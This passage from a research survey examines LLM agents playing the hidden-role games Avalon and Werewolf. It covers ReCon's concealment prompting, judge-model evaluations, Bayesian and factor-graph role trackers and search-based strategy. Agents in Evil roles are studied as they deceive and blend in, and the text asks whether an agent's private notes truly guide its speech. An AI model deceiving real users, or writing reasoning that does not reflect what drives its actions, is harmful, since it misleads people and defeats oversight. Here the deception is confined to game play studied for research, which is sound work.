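Wang and colleagues attribute part of ReCon's better concealment to this private space. They suggest that models tend to repeat the information in their prompts, and that writing it down privately makes them less likely to repeat it aloud. If so, a model playing Merlin may stop announcing its role because it can state the role privately instead, without having learned anything about the Assassin's beliefs.

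The tests that removed only Guess or only View are the best evidence that perspective-taking helps. Without View, for example, the agent could still think privately and rewrite its speech, but Good won less often. More time to think can't easily explain the difference, unless the extra prompt helped regardless of its content.

The View prompt asks how each role would react to the draft and whether the draft contains clues to the speaker's own role. A model can answer the second question without considering anyone's beliefs, by looking for words such as "Merlin" or for claims it has no public evidence for. Removing View removes both questions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of perspective-taking. Removing Guess has a similar problem, because Guess also supplies the agent with notes from earlier turns.

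Two control versions of the agent could separate these explanations. Both would keep the same model, number of prompts and private space. In the first, the agent would only reread and improve its draft at the View step. In the second, it would check the draft for clues to its role but would not consider other players' reactions. If both versions played as well as full ReCon, the gain would come from revising and checking for leaks. If full ReCon still did better, and mainly for players with secrets to keep, the case that reasoning about nested beliefs helps would be much stronger.

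One of Wang and colleagues' results suggests that considering other players' views is not enough by itself. Adding the role-guessing step to a version without refinement made concealment worse, as did adding the listener-analysis step to a version without formulation, though other qualities mostly improved. Perhaps an agent that has just worked out everyone's role has more to give away, and one that analyses its listeners without a private stage lets some of the analysis into its speech. Wang and colleagues conclude that to conceal information well, role-guessing needs the refinement stage and listener analysis needs the formulation stage.

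ReCon also doesn't stop the model from getting facts in its prompt wrong. In one example, Percival begins his private reasoning by identifying Players 1 and 6 as Merlin and Morgana, as the game had told him, but then names Players 3 and 6 as the pair. Perspective-taking can't make up for losing a fact like this. ReCon's Percival also failed to infer that a player who proposes a team with Merlin on it is probably Morgana.

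### What the private notes reveal

ReCon produces a written thought alongside each speech, so researchers can compare the two. In one example, the model playing the Assassin has to comment on a team of two Good players. It writes privately that it needs to blend in while looking for Merlin, and that it should neither fully agree nor fully disagree, to avoid standing out or seeming too compliant. It then tells the other players that both team members look like good choices but warns against jumping to conclusions.

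These notes contain a nested belief, since the Assassin predicts how the others would see him if he agreed too readily. His speech fits the plan, so in this case at least, the model appears to have used its prediction of the listeners' reactions to shape what it said.

Wang and colleagues argue that such notes let users see the intentions behind a deception. They admit it is hard to tell whether the notes are genuine, but they found that the notes consistently matched the agents' interests in the game and took this as a sign of reliability. This is weak evidence because the prompt states the Assassin's goal, so a model asked to write down his thoughts will produce thoughts that fit that goal whether or not they guide its statements.

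ReCon makes it easy to test whether an agent's notes guide its speech, because the agent reads the notes before writing the speech. A researcher could edit Merlin's notes to say that the Assassin already suspects Player 4, leave everything else unchanged, and have the model write the speech. Merlin should take more risks if the belief guides what he says, while an unchanged speech would mean that the notes don't explain it.

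### GPT-4 as judge of the speeches

Wang and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of what Good players said. They collected prompts from 20 full games and had four methods respond to each one: ReCon, ReCon without refinement, ReCon without formulation, and chain of thought. This gave more than 2,300 responses, or roughly 580 for each method. GPT-4 then compared them in pairs on six qualities:

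- concealment, or how well the player avoided exposing information
- logic
- contribution to the team's success
- persuasiveness
- information, or how much useful content the speech contained
- creativity

GPT-4 preferred ReCon to chain of thought on all six qualities, but these preferences are weaker evidence than the win rates. GPT-4 did ReCon's rewriting in the live games, so it may have written some of the responses it judged, and it may favour its own style. For every quality except concealment, it also read the private thoughts. ReCon produces an initial thought, a draft, a refined thought and a final speech, so GPT-4 saw much more reasoning from it and could credit a speech for logic that the other players never heard.

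The concealment score covers only Merlin and Percival, because Servants have nothing to hide and Wang and colleagues didn't judge the Evil side's speeches. So it can't show whether ReCon helps Evil players pass for Good, although the win rates suggest that ReCon helps them in some way.

ReCon improved persuasiveness less than Wang and colleagues expected. They attribute this to the private thinking, which made speeches shorter and removed rallying cries about uniting to defeat evil. If they are right, GPT-4's persuasiveness scores partly reflected how enthusiastic a speech was.

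One published comparison shows how far such a judgment can be from good play. The proposed team is the Assassin and Morgana, who are both Evil. With chain-of-thought prompting, Percival supports them both and agrees that the team should include at least one Evil player "initially for balance". With ReCon, he suggests bringing in other players. GPT-4 rates the ReCon speech higher for logic and contribution, but the chain-of-thought speech higher for persuasiveness and information. The chain-of-thought speech does give reasons, and its confident case for a disastrous team might well persuade people. A better measure would be how many players changed their votes after hearing each speech, and whether the new votes were right.

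### ReCon and ReAct with GPT-5.4

Saad and colleagues came closest to a replication with a recent model by comparing the ReCon and ReAct answers that GPT-5.4 wrote for each of AVCORP's 1,000 rounds.

The ReAct prompt has the model pick the most important open question, find one fact that bears on it, and check its conclusion against something a player said or how someone voted. The ReCon prompt instead has the model ask, for each player, whether an Evil player in that position would have behaved differently from a Good player. The model then reviews its conclusions from the other players' perspectives and checks that they have enough evidence, agree with earlier rounds, and fit what the Investigator would say aloud.

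Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer on four criteria and chose the better one. It picked ReCon's answer in 63.9% of pairs, although ReAct had a slightly higher average score (3.9 out of 4, against 3.8). This was possible because an answer won automatically if it was the only one to meet all four criteria. When both answers met them, the model compared the two directly, knowing the true roles.

| | Pairs | ReCon chosen | ReAct chosen |
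|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers met all criteria | 791 | 586 | 205 |
| Only one did | 187 | 53 | 134 |
| Neither did | 22 | 16 | 6 |

These counts follow from the percentages Saad and colleagues report. In the 22 pairs where neither answer met all the criteria, the judge corrected the better one before using it.

ReCon won 74% of the direct comparisons, while ReAct won 72% of the pairs that the criteria decided. ReAct's largest advantage was in matching the level of suspicion to the evidence, where 94.3% of its answers passed, compared with 89.1% of ReCon's. ReCon thus made more of the errors that the criteria covered, but the judge usually preferred its answers when they contained none of these errors. Saad and colleagues say that deeper answers did better in the direct comparisons.

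The judge always saw ReAct's answer first, which could have biased its choices. Two people reviewed 100 of the pairs with the order balanced and without knowing which method had produced which answer. One chose ReCon 56 times and the other 57. The judge also chose ReCon 56 times in this sample, so the order probably didn't matter much. But 56 out of 100 is close to an even split, so the human choices alone don't establish a preference for ReCon.

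The comparison provides little evidence about the claims from 2023, because nobody played a game with either method. The Investigator has no secret to protect, so ReCon's check for revealing remarks is of little use. Both methods also used the same answer form, so the ReAct answers include nested beliefs too. The test therefore compares two ways of organizing an analysis. Saad and colleagues give accuracy figures only for the answers they kept, so it is unclear which method identified the Evil players more often.

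### What is left for a recent model

Models now often reason privately before they answer, which gives them much of what ReCon's formulation stage provided in 2023. The refinement stage could still help, but no one seems to have tested it on such a model in live Avalon games.

Ellawela's GPT-5.1 agents suggest that recent models may need this prompting less. They had no separate step for imagining how each role would interpret a draft statement, yet in the main set of games the Assassins found Merlin no more often than chance. Adding ReCon's refinement to Merlin alone, and then to the Assassin alone, would help show whether Merlin hid well or the Assassins guessed badly.

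Evidence from outside Avalon suggests that keeping secrets may no longer be the main difficulty. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests how well agents manage private information when they talk to one another. The best set-up, GPT-5 with the ToM-Coach aid (for "theory of mind"), scored 0.62 overall, while people scored 0.84. The human sample was small, with only three participants in each of five scenarios. GPT-5.2 judged all the conversations.

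GPT-5 rarely leaked private information, scoring 0.02 for privacy violations against 0.00 for people. The largest relative gap was in asking for the right information, where it scored 0.32 against 0.78 for people. In Avalon, a prompt that only checks a speech for leaks would not correct that weakness. A player also has to ask questions whose answers would tell suspects apart, and ReCon has no step for choosing those questions.

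## Letting a probability model track the roles

A probability model can express degrees of suspicion, which ReCon's role guesses cannot. Several systems therefore calculate role probabilities with explicit arithmetic and use the language model to read and write the discussion.

If an agent plays better after researchers replace only its belief tracker, poor tracking was part of its problem. In most of these systems, however, researchers changed something else at the same time.

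### One failed quest, worked through

Player 3 is a Servant in a five-player game. Players 1 and 2 go on the first quest, and one of them votes to fail it. Before the quest, each of the six possible Evil pairs had a probability of 1/6. AvalonBench's Servant bot would now rule out Players 4 and 5 as a pair and treat the other five pairs as equally likely. With Bayes' rule, Player 3 can also weight each pair by how probable it made the result.

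Assume each Evil player on a quest independently plays a fail with probability 0.8. If only one of Players 1 and 2 is Evil, the chance of one fail is 0.8. If both are Evil, one has to play a fail and the other a success, which has probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Multiplying these chances by 1/6 and rescaling the results to add to 100% gives the new probabilities.

| Evil pair | Before | Chance of exactly one fail | After |
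|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 16.7% | 0.32 | 9.1% |
| 1 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 2 and 5 | 16.7% each | 0.80 | 22.7% each |
| 4 and 5 | 16.7% | 0 | 0% |

Player 1 belongs to the first pair and to two of the mixed pairs, so he is Evil with probability 0.55. Player 4 is Evil with probability 0.45. Elimination alone would give 0.60 and 0.40. Those probabilities would be exactly right against AvalonBench's own Evil bots, because a lone Evil bot always plays a fail and two together always produce one fail.

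In the AvalonBench example, where Players 2 and 5 are Evil, more accurate arithmetic would not change Player 3's choice. Players 2, 3 and 4 go on the next quest, which again receives one fail vote. By the same calculation, the probability of being Evil is now 0.64 for Player 2, 0.50 each for Players 1 and 4, and 0.36 for Player 5. Player 3 would still choose Player 5, who has the lowest probability, as his partner for the third quest, and Good would still lose.

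Votes can correct the mistake. Player 5 approved the team of 2, 3 and 4 without being on it. Suppose Good players approve a team they are not on 30% of the time, and Evil players approve a team with their partner on it 80% of the time. This vote raises Player 5's probability of being Evil to 0.60 and lowers that of Players 1 and 4 to 0.31 each. Player 3 would then pick Player 1 or Player 4, who are both Good.

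The 30% and 80% are invented, and a real system has to get such numbers from somewhere. DeepRole, the program by Serrino and colleagues that plays without talking, takes them from strategies it computes for every role. It keeps a probability for each of the 60 role assignments:

P(assignment | history) ∝ P(assignment) × C × the product, over all players, of P(that player's moves | what the player would know)

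C is 0 if the history rules the assignment out and 1 otherwise. The formula needs C because the last term treats players one at a time. If Players 4 and 5 were the Evil pair, Players 1 and 2 would each have played a success, and the separate calculations for those two would not account for the fail that came back. In tests between versions of the program, the version without this logical step (and without a special layer in its neural network) was the weakest. DeepRole also searches ahead over possible moves, so its wins do not show how much its beliefs contribute on their own.

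### GRAIL's factor graph

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of belief tracker with a language model that talks. The agent, GRAIL, plays only as Good, in a six-player game with four Servants, two Evil players and no special roles. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026.

A puzzle motivates the use of a probability model. Two of five players are Evil. Alice and Bob go on a quest that fails, and then Carol and Dave go on another that fails. Each team must have had one Evil player, so Eve, who went on neither quest, is certainly Good. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got this wrong.

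GRAIL tracks the players' roles with a factor graph, a network that breaks a large probability calculation into small pieces. Some nodes represent each player's side and each quest's team, votes and result. The other nodes, called factors, are functions that score combinations of values for the nodes connected to them. One factor gives an assignment of sides a score of 1 if it has exactly two Evil players and 0 otherwise. Each player also has a factor for the probability that they are Evil, given the record so far.

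A small neural network supplies these probabilities. Rahimirad and colleagues trained it on the teams, votes and results, but not the chat, of about 104,000 online games, and found that 2,500 to 5,000 games would have worked about as well. The record includes only the approved team for each quest, so the graph omits rejected proposals.

Belief propagation then combines the pieces by passing messages along the connections. Each player's node sends the "exactly two" factor a message about how likely that player is to be Evil, given the other evidence. The factor sends back how well Good and Evil each fit that player, given the messages from the other players. For example, if two players look very likely to be Evil, the messages to everyone else favour Good. The program repeats this until the beliefs stop changing or it reaches 20 rounds.

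GRAIL uses the "max-product" version, which compares the most likely assignment in which a player is Evil with the most likely one in which he is Good. The result can differ from an ordinary probability. In the table above, the most likely pair with Player 1 and the most likely pair without him each have a probability of 22.7%, so max-product would rate him at 0.50, while adding up all the pairs that include him gives 0.55. Rahimirad and colleagues chose max-product because it works better with fixed constraints such as the number of Evil players.

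GRAIL's graph, as described, has no factor for the rule that a failed quest must have included an Evil player. The neural network has to learn this rule from past games, one player at a time, whereas DeepRole enforces it. The graph also has nothing that would force Eve's probability of being Evil to zero.

### How much the dialogue adds

The language model supplies a prior for each player, a starting probability that the graph combines with the other evidence. It reads the chat and GRAIL's current beliefs and answers "increase", "decrease" or "same" for each player. The program turns these answers into 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5. With β at 0.1, a player whose remarks look suspicious starts at 0.6. Rahimirad and colleagues keep β close to zero in early rounds, when players have little evidence to base their remarks on, and set it lower for smaller models.

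They rated these judgments by how well "increase" picked out Evil players. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, had an F1 of 0.47 with 8 billion parameters, 0.60 with 70 billion and 0.73 with 405 billion. They also recomputed the beliefs with different values of the weight β. With the largest model, the score for belief accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. With the smallest, it fell from 0.89 to 0.76 as β rose from 0.05 to 0.25. So in games between models, once the graph had the votes and quest results, the beliefs gained little accuracy from a good reading of the chat and became less accurate with a poor one.

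With the prior, GRAIL had confident and accurate beliefs by the third round instead of the fourth or fifth. The prior made a more visible difference in games against people. Some of its effect may come from counting the same evidence twice, because the language model is prompted to consider suspicious voting, which the neural network already uses.

Another test removed GRAIL's two sources of belief, the graph and the language model's judgments, one at a time. With only the graph, GRAIL won 75% of its games even when the 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote its messages. With only the language model's judgments, it did much worse as the model got smaller. The full version beat both at every size. GRAIL chooses teams and votes by a fixed rule, so these versions differ mainly in where their beliefs come from. Of the study's tests, this one comes closest to replacing only the tracker, and it suggests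 that small models track roles badly.

The version without the graph was at a disadvantage, though. Its beliefs could take only three values: 0.5 + β, 0.5 and 0.5 − β. After the first team, which it always approves, GRAIL approves a team only if every member is below 0.5. The prompt describes "same" as the safer answer when evidence is thin, so a cautious model would leave many players at exactly 0.5 and reject teams that include them. Evil wins after five rejections in a row. The comparison would have shown more about how well the model tracks roles if the same rule had been applied to probabilities the model gave itself.

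### GRAIL against larger reasoning models

Rahimirad and colleagues also compared GRAIL with agents that relied on a language model for their decisions. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's o4-mini reason at length before answering. GRAIL and ReCon both ran on GPT-4.1, which answers without that step. These models date from 2025 and are much less capable than those of late 2026. Each matchup had 20 games, and the table shows how many Good won.

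| Agents playing Good | Against random Evil | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini | Total of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 19 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18 | 7 | 14 | 18 | 57 |
| ReCon | 16 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 34 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 |

GRAIL and DeepSeek-R1 performed almost equally well, so a large enough reasoning model can apparently play well without the graph. However, R1 wrote about 45,000 tokens per game, compared with GRAIL's 4,000. The smaller versions of R1 were much weaker, and GRAIL with the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the 70-billion-parameter version of R1.

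The graph was most useful late in the game. When Rahimirad and colleagues scored each vote as a prediction of whether the team had an Evil player on it, o4-mini and ReCon got worse in the fifth round, while GRAIL still did well. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a similar decline in other strategic games, where changes in a model's beliefs matched Bayes' rule less and less closely as play went on. Fine-tuning can also improve role inference without an external tracker. Zhang and colleagues used it to raise a small Qwen model's accuracy at naming players' sides in Avalon from about 55% to 78%.

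GRAIL's fixed voting rule may explain part of its advantage over ReCon and o4-mini. Without GRAIL, the 405-billion-parameter Llama played worse than the 70-billion-parameter one because, as the transcripts show, its Good players gave in when Evil players asked to join the team. They may have believed the Evil players or gone along without being convinced. Under GRAIL's rule, a request can affect a vote only by shifting the prior.

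A single GRAIL agent made little difference to its team's results. A team of four ReCon agents won 8 of 40 games against ReCon and o4-mini, and replacing one member of the team with GRAIL raised this only to 9. The team won 17 games with two GRAIL agents and 27 with four. A proposal needs four of the six votes, so a lone player with accurate beliefs can do little without persuading others. Rahimirad and colleagues report that GRAIL often fails to explain its reasoning persuasively and that several copies of it repeat one another.

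GRAIL still made inaccurate claims in its messages, even with better beliefs about the roles. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, found claims that contradicted the game record in 9% of GRAIL's messages with the largest Llama model and 25% with the smallest.

### Thirty games with people

In the human study, two people played Evil against a Good team of one person and three AI agents. The 44 participants were students. Each session had one game with GRAIL and one with o4-mini, in varying order. Nobody told the participants about the agents beforehand. Two groups of three played at the same time in one room, so that everyone could see six people at computers, and the software delayed the agents' messages to imitate typing. Some participants still noticed that not every player was human.

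The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27%). The gap is large, but with so few games it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in Rahimirad and colleagues' test (p = 0.054). GRAIL's votes distinguished teams without evil players from teams with them significantly better than the votes of o4-mini or the human players did.

The 67% does not show that GRAIL plays Good better than people do, because no game had four humans on the Good side. The study also changed the belief tracker, the voting rule and the language model at once, so its results don't show which one made the difference.

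Participants rated each Good player from 1 to 5. For helpfulness of comments, Evil players gave GRAIL 3.88, o4-mini 2.95 and the human Good player 3.57. Human Good players gave GRAIL 3.69 and o4-mini 3.40. Overall, GRAIL scored significantly higher than the human Good players for helpful comments but not for contribution to the team's success. Each game had only one human on the Good side, so only Evil players rated the human Good players, and the comparison between them and GRAIL relies largely on opponents' ratings.

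### CSP4SDG: rule out, then score

GRAIL needs thousands of past games for its neural network. Xu, Meng and colleagues, in *CSP4SDG*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, do without training. Their program treats role identification as a constraint satisfaction problem, a search for every assignment that breaks none of a set of rules. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, converts the game log into four types of constraint:

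- Evidence fixes a player's role, as when the Assassin correctly names Merlin.
- A phenomenon limits who can hold which role. One fail, for example, means at least one Evil player on the team.
- An assertion is a definite claim, such as "I am Percival" or "Player 2 is Evil".
- A hypothesis is a weaker hint, such as a vague suspicion or a vote.

Evidence and phenomena are hard constraints, and the program deletes any assignment that violates one. It scores each remaining assignment *a* with the soft constraints:

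S(a) = w<sup>n</sup> × (1 + the sum of the weights of the hypotheses that fit *a*)

Here *n* is the number of assertions that fit *a*, and *w* is 10,000 in the experiments. Dividing each score by the total gives a probability.

In the worked example, the hard constraints rule out Players 4 and 5 as the Evil pair and leave the other five pairs equally likely, as the AvalonBench bot would. If someone then hints that Player 2 is Evil and the hint has a weight of 0.5, the three pairs with Player 2 score 1.5 each and the other two score 1 each. Player 2's probability of being Evil rises from 60% to 69%.

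If someone asserts it instead, the probability rises above 99.99%. The published formula does not depend on who is speaking, so an Evil Player 1 could frame Player 2 with one uncontested lie. Xu and colleagues prove that heavily weighted assertions work almost exactly like hard rules when they are all true, but in Avalon they often aren't all true.

#### Weighting hints by information gain

The weights of hypotheses can be set by hand or by information gain, which is how much a hint would reduce uncertainty, measured as entropy. When possibilities are equally likely, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so five pairs have an entropy of log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 2.32 bits. If "Player 2 is Evil" is true, three pairs remain (1.58 bits), so the gain is 0.74 bits. If "Player 4 is Evil" is true, two pairs remain (1 bit), so the gain is 1.32 bits.

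The accusation against Player 4 therefore gets almost twice the weight, although the failed quest gives less reason to believe it. The accusation would raise Player 4's probability of being Evil from 40% to 61%. Information gain measures how much Player 3 would learn from a hint if it were true, not how far he should trust it. The choice of weights hardly mattered, since weights set by hand gave almost the same accuracy.

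#### Accuracy on games between people

Xu and colleagues tested the solver on Avalon-NLU, the six-player games with chat. Their main measure is the average probability that a method assigns to each player's true role, including the viewer's own. The table adds a baseline, calculated from the rules, for a player who uses only the information that comes with his role at the start. The language model is GPT-4o-mini.

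| Point of view | Starting knowledge only | Solver | Language model | Language model given the solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Percival | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Merlin | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Assassin | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Outside observer | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

(Xu and colleagues list other chance levels for three of these rows, 0.40 for Merlin and Percival and 0.27 for the observer.)

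The solver helps Servants most. But the averages appear to include the round after the Assassin's guess, when accuracy jumps and the log can reveal who Merlin and the Assassin are. On AvalonLogs, a collection of 12,699 games without chat, the solver reached only 0.42 for Servants in six-player games.

The solver gives the Assassin almost no help. An Assassin finds Merlin by noticing that a voter seems to know too much, but the solver treats a vote as a hint about who is on the team and has no rule for noticing this.

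The language model's scores are too low to be a fair measure of its deduction. An Assassin who only repeated his own role and his partner's would score 0.33, and the model scored 0.13. Four other models of the time did about as badly, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the weakness is conceptual and will probably persist in later models. The prompt may also be a cause. The extended version, *CSP4SDG* (2025), describes the prompt as naming the viewer's role but does not mention private knowledge, such as who the other Evil player is.

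Even when given the solver's probabilities, the model did not match the solver. It scored 0.12 for Servants, when copying the solver's answer would have scored 0.60. On AvalonLogs, where there was no chat to interfere, the model did little more than copy the solver's answer.

### Better beliefs, same decision-maker

GRAIL takes decisions away from the language model, and CSP4SDG does not play at all. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a Werewolf experiment in which a language model receives a list of suspects from an external tracker but makes its own decisions. Unlike CSP4SDG's solver, the tracker gives a claim less weight if the speaker has low credibility.

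Good won 39.0% of 200 games with the list and 20.5% of 200 games without it, using the same random seeds. The witch, a Good player who can poison one person, mistakenly killed 4 Good players with the list and 22 without it.

Two other results weaken this as evidence that poor belief tracking had held the model back. The players' actions matched the tracker's top suspect only about 21% of the time. Good also won 31.3% of games when only the werewolves received the list, compared with 25.3% when only Good did. The werewolves already know who is on their side, so better role beliefs can hardly explain why giving them the list would help Good. The gap between these two figures could be chance, since each comes from 150 games, but both are well below the 39.0% that Good won when everyone had the list.

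Gao and colleagues do not establish what caused the improvement. The list may have made players more cautious, regardless of the names on it. Giving players a list in the same format but with the names shuffled would test this. If Good still won more often, the improvement would have little to do with knowing who the werewolves are.

A more forceful prompt to follow the list did not help either. It raised the model's agreement with the list's top suspect only from 25% to 28%, and Good won slightly less often. The tracker's estimates were often too weak to justify following them. When only Good had the list, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 38% for a random pick.

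### Opponents who play differently

A tracker's beliefs are only as accurate as its assumptions about how people play. Suppose the first quest in the worked example had succeeded. If Evil players fail quests 80% of the time, Player 1's probability of being Evil drops from 0.50 to 0.24. If they fail them 40% of the time, it drops only to 0.41. An Evil player who knows that Player 3 assumes 80% can therefore gain a lot of trust by letting one quest succeed, as a "sleeper agent" aims to do.

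GRAIL learned its assumptions from AvalonLogs, a record of games people played online. The data includes games with Merlin and Percival, whose votes reflect private knowledge, but GRAIL plays games without either role. It still did well against language models and students, so at least some of what it learned carries over. Its role estimates were less confident against people than against models, which Rahimirad and colleagues attribute to people being better at deception. Participants each played only one game with GRAIL, so they had little chance to find and exploit patterns in its play.

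DeepRole does not depend on human data because it computes strategies for both sides, but people may play differently. When DeepRole played with humans and three quests failed, it was often because the program had not worked out who was Evil.

### Beliefs about beliefs

GRAIL and CSP4SDG estimate who holds which role, but not what a particular player thinks of the others. Rahimirad and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out playing Merlin and makes a good Evil agent hard to build, since both have to predict how they look to other players.

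A probability model could in principle also do this. Dan, as Merlin, knows everything that Ben, the Assassin, knows about who is Good. Before each vote, he could run Ben's calculation on the public record and see how far a correct vote would raise Ben's suspicion of him. DeepRole, which can play both Merlin and Evil, does something similar by working out what the public record implies for every role. In games with four humans, it won 67.4% of the time as Evil, compared with 59.7% for humans playing Evil in all-human games.

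But DeepRole does not use anything players say. Once players talk, Dan also has to estimate how Ben interpreted a remark, and two listeners may interpret it differently. He would need a separate set of beliefs for each listener, and a language model that can judge how a sentence sounds to someone who knows who is Evil.

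## Choosing teams and votes: search, code and training

Some methods change how a player chooses teams, votes and quest cards, with little change to how it tracks roles. If the player then wins more games but identifies roles no more accurately, poor strategy explained some of its earlier losses. Most experiments can't show this because few measure role identification alongside wins. The clearest evidence comes from Evil players, because they know from the start who is on which side and so can't lose by misjudging it.

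### Strategist: a language model writes the scoring rule

Asking a language model for every move is slow and expensive. An Avalon player makes at least 20 moves per game, and looking ahead multiplies the number of calls to the model. In *Strategist*, Light, Cai and colleagues (2024) instead have the model write a short Python function that estimates each player's chance of winning from a given situation. A search program then uses this function to choose moves.

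The outer loop improves the function:

1. The program takes one of the two best functions so far and finds the situations where its estimate differed most from what the search found by looking ahead.
2. The model reads descriptions of these situations and suggests improvements, which join a queue of ideas.
3. The program picks an idea and a function, and the model rewrites the function to include the idea.
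4. The new function plays simulated games against other functions. Its win rate becomes its score, and the idea gets credit for any gain over the old function.

To pick an idea, the program adds a bonus for ideas it has rarely tried:

average gain + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of revisions so far, n is how many times the program has used the idea, and c sets the size of the bonus. If N is 20 and c is 0.1, an idea with an average gain of 0.03 over ten uses scores 0.085, while one with a gain of 0.01 from a single use scores 0.18. The program will probably try the second idea again, because one noisy result is weak evidence of its value.

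Because roles are hidden, the inner search starts from the agent's estimates of how likely each player is to be Evil and to be Merlin, which a language model updates after reading the discussion. The search then draws a complete set of roles that fits these estimates, plays the game forward, and uses the function to score the position it reaches. It repeats this with other draws and picks the move with the best average score.

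Cleo, the Servant who saw Ada and Ben's quest fail, has five possible Evil pairs to consider. One published function gives Good an 80% chance of winning if the proposed team has no Evil player and 20% otherwise. If Cleo thinks the five pairs equally likely, a team of herself, Ada and Dan has no Evil player only if Ben and Eve are the Evil pair, so Good's estimated chance of winning is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the discussion raises the probability she gives that pair to 40%, the estimate rises to 0.44, and this becomes her best team. Changing the function's 80% to 90% would not alter her choice, so a Servant's choice of team depends mostly on her beliefs about who is Evil.

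Merlin's choices depend much more on the function, because he has to weigh keeping Evil players off the team against the risk of exposing himself. The published function handles this badly. When the Assassin guesses who Merlin is, it gives Good a 10% chance of winning if the Assassin was on the quest team and 90% if he wasn't. It looks up Merlin's seat but never uses it, and it doesn't take Merlin's votes into account.

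#### Speaking from a worksheet

After the search picks a team or vote, the language model fills in a worksheet of up to six questions and turns the answers into a speech supporting that move. The outer loop revises the worksheet too. Simulated listeners rate how much each speech changed their suspicions, and Merlin's worksheet gets the lower of two scores, one for how well he hid from Evil players and one for how well he avoided looking Evil to Good players. Neither score measures whether he steered anyone towards a team with no Evil players.

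In one example, Player 0 is Merlin, Players 2 and 4 are Evil, and the search picks Players 0 and 1 for the first quest. The worksheet includes a question about the voting patterns Merlin has seen. Nobody has voted yet, but Merlin says in his speech that the votes suggest Players 1 and 2 are working together. He also casts suspicion on Player 3, who is Good, and then proposes a team with Player 1, whom he has just accused. The speech hides what Merlin knows, but it would be little help to a Servant.

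#### Results against agents and people

Strategist won 52.5% (± 2.5 points) of its Avalon games against ReAct agents, so the two may be equally good. It won 61.1% (± 5.5 points) against an adapted version of ReCon. It also did better than a version of DeepRole, 44% to 33%, but Light and colleagues had limited both to 160 simulated games of training, so the result doesn't carry over to the fully trained DeepRole that played well against people.

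In the human study, ten graduate students each joined five Strategist agents in six-player games. The students won 36.7% of their games and the agents 33.3%, which is no real difference, although the paper's introduction claims that the agents had higher win rates than human players. Each student played one game with discussion and three without. The main text counts 30 games, and 11 wins in 30 is 36.7%, so the comparison probably covers only the games without discussion. A student on the Good side also won or lost together with three agents.

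Light and colleagues did not directly measure how well players identified roles. They report how often players voted correctly, but Merlin and the Evil players can vote correctly from private knowledge, and either may vote wrongly on purpose. Human votes varied with the player's role, while Strategist's votes were much the same in every role. Light and colleagues call this strategic randomization and say it makes the agents harder to read. Indiscriminate votes would also make them harder to read, and would give a Servant no guidance.

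The survey is consistent with either interpretation. Strategist was rated higher than people for concealment but lower for reasoning, deduction and cooperation. The participants rated the agents, but an experimenter rated the participants, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

The wins also don't show what limited the other agents, because Strategist differs from ReAct and ReCon in its beliefs, moves and speeches. A cleaner test would keep the belief estimates fixed, score them against the true roles, and replace only the function. In the closest published comparison, functions from different improvement methods played against each other. Strategist's won 59% of games (±11 points) and the best rival method's won 55% (±6.5 points), so even that difference could be noise.

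### AvalonPlay: what talk did for Good

In *Cooperation on the Fly*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023) studied the leader's choice of team. Their seven-player benchmark, AvalonPlay, pits Merlin, Percival and two Servants against Morgana, the Assassin and a Minion. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B, so the scores are out of date.

AvalonPlay makes deduction easier than real Avalon. Evil players have to sabotage every quest they join, so a successful quest among the first three proves that everyone on it is Good. The last two quests fail only if two players sabotage them, so a team with one Evil player still succeeds. Good wins with three successful quests, whether or not the Assassin then finds Merlin.

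Each pairing of models played 30 games. GPT-4 did best as Good, and only GPT-4 won clearly more quests in later rounds than in earlier ones. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned from what it saw. Part of the rise may come from the rules, because a Good leader who joins the team and picks the other members at random gets a winning team 20% of the time on the second and third quests but 50% on the fourth and fifth.

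The remaining tests used GPT-4 in every seat, again with 30 games per setting:

| Setting | Games won by Good | Quests won by Good | Winning teams chosen by Good leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| With discussion | 50.0% | 51.3% | 64.0% |
| Without discussion | 46.6% | 48.0% | 69.3% |
| Chain of thought | 53.3% | 54.7% | 70.7% |
| ReAct | 50.0% | 52.6% | 63.4% |
| CodeAct | 63.3% | 59.3% | 83.0% |

With discussion, Good won one more game in 30, but leaders chose slightly worse teams. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so discussion had no measurable benefit for Good. The comparison also unfairly favored discussion, because Merlin faced no penalty for saying too much.

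Talk helped so little partly because players got public facts wrong. In a published discussion before the fifth quest, Player 5 said that Player 6 hadn't been on a quest recently, even though Player 6 had been on the previous one and Player 2 had just said so. Shi and colleagues also found that players tended to reason from the latest round and forget the early ones.

#### CodeAct: picking a team with a program

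Before a leader picks a team, CodeAct retrieves the leader's private knowledge and the history of quests. GPT-4 then writes a Python program to select the players most likely to be Good, runs it, and corrects the code if it crashes.

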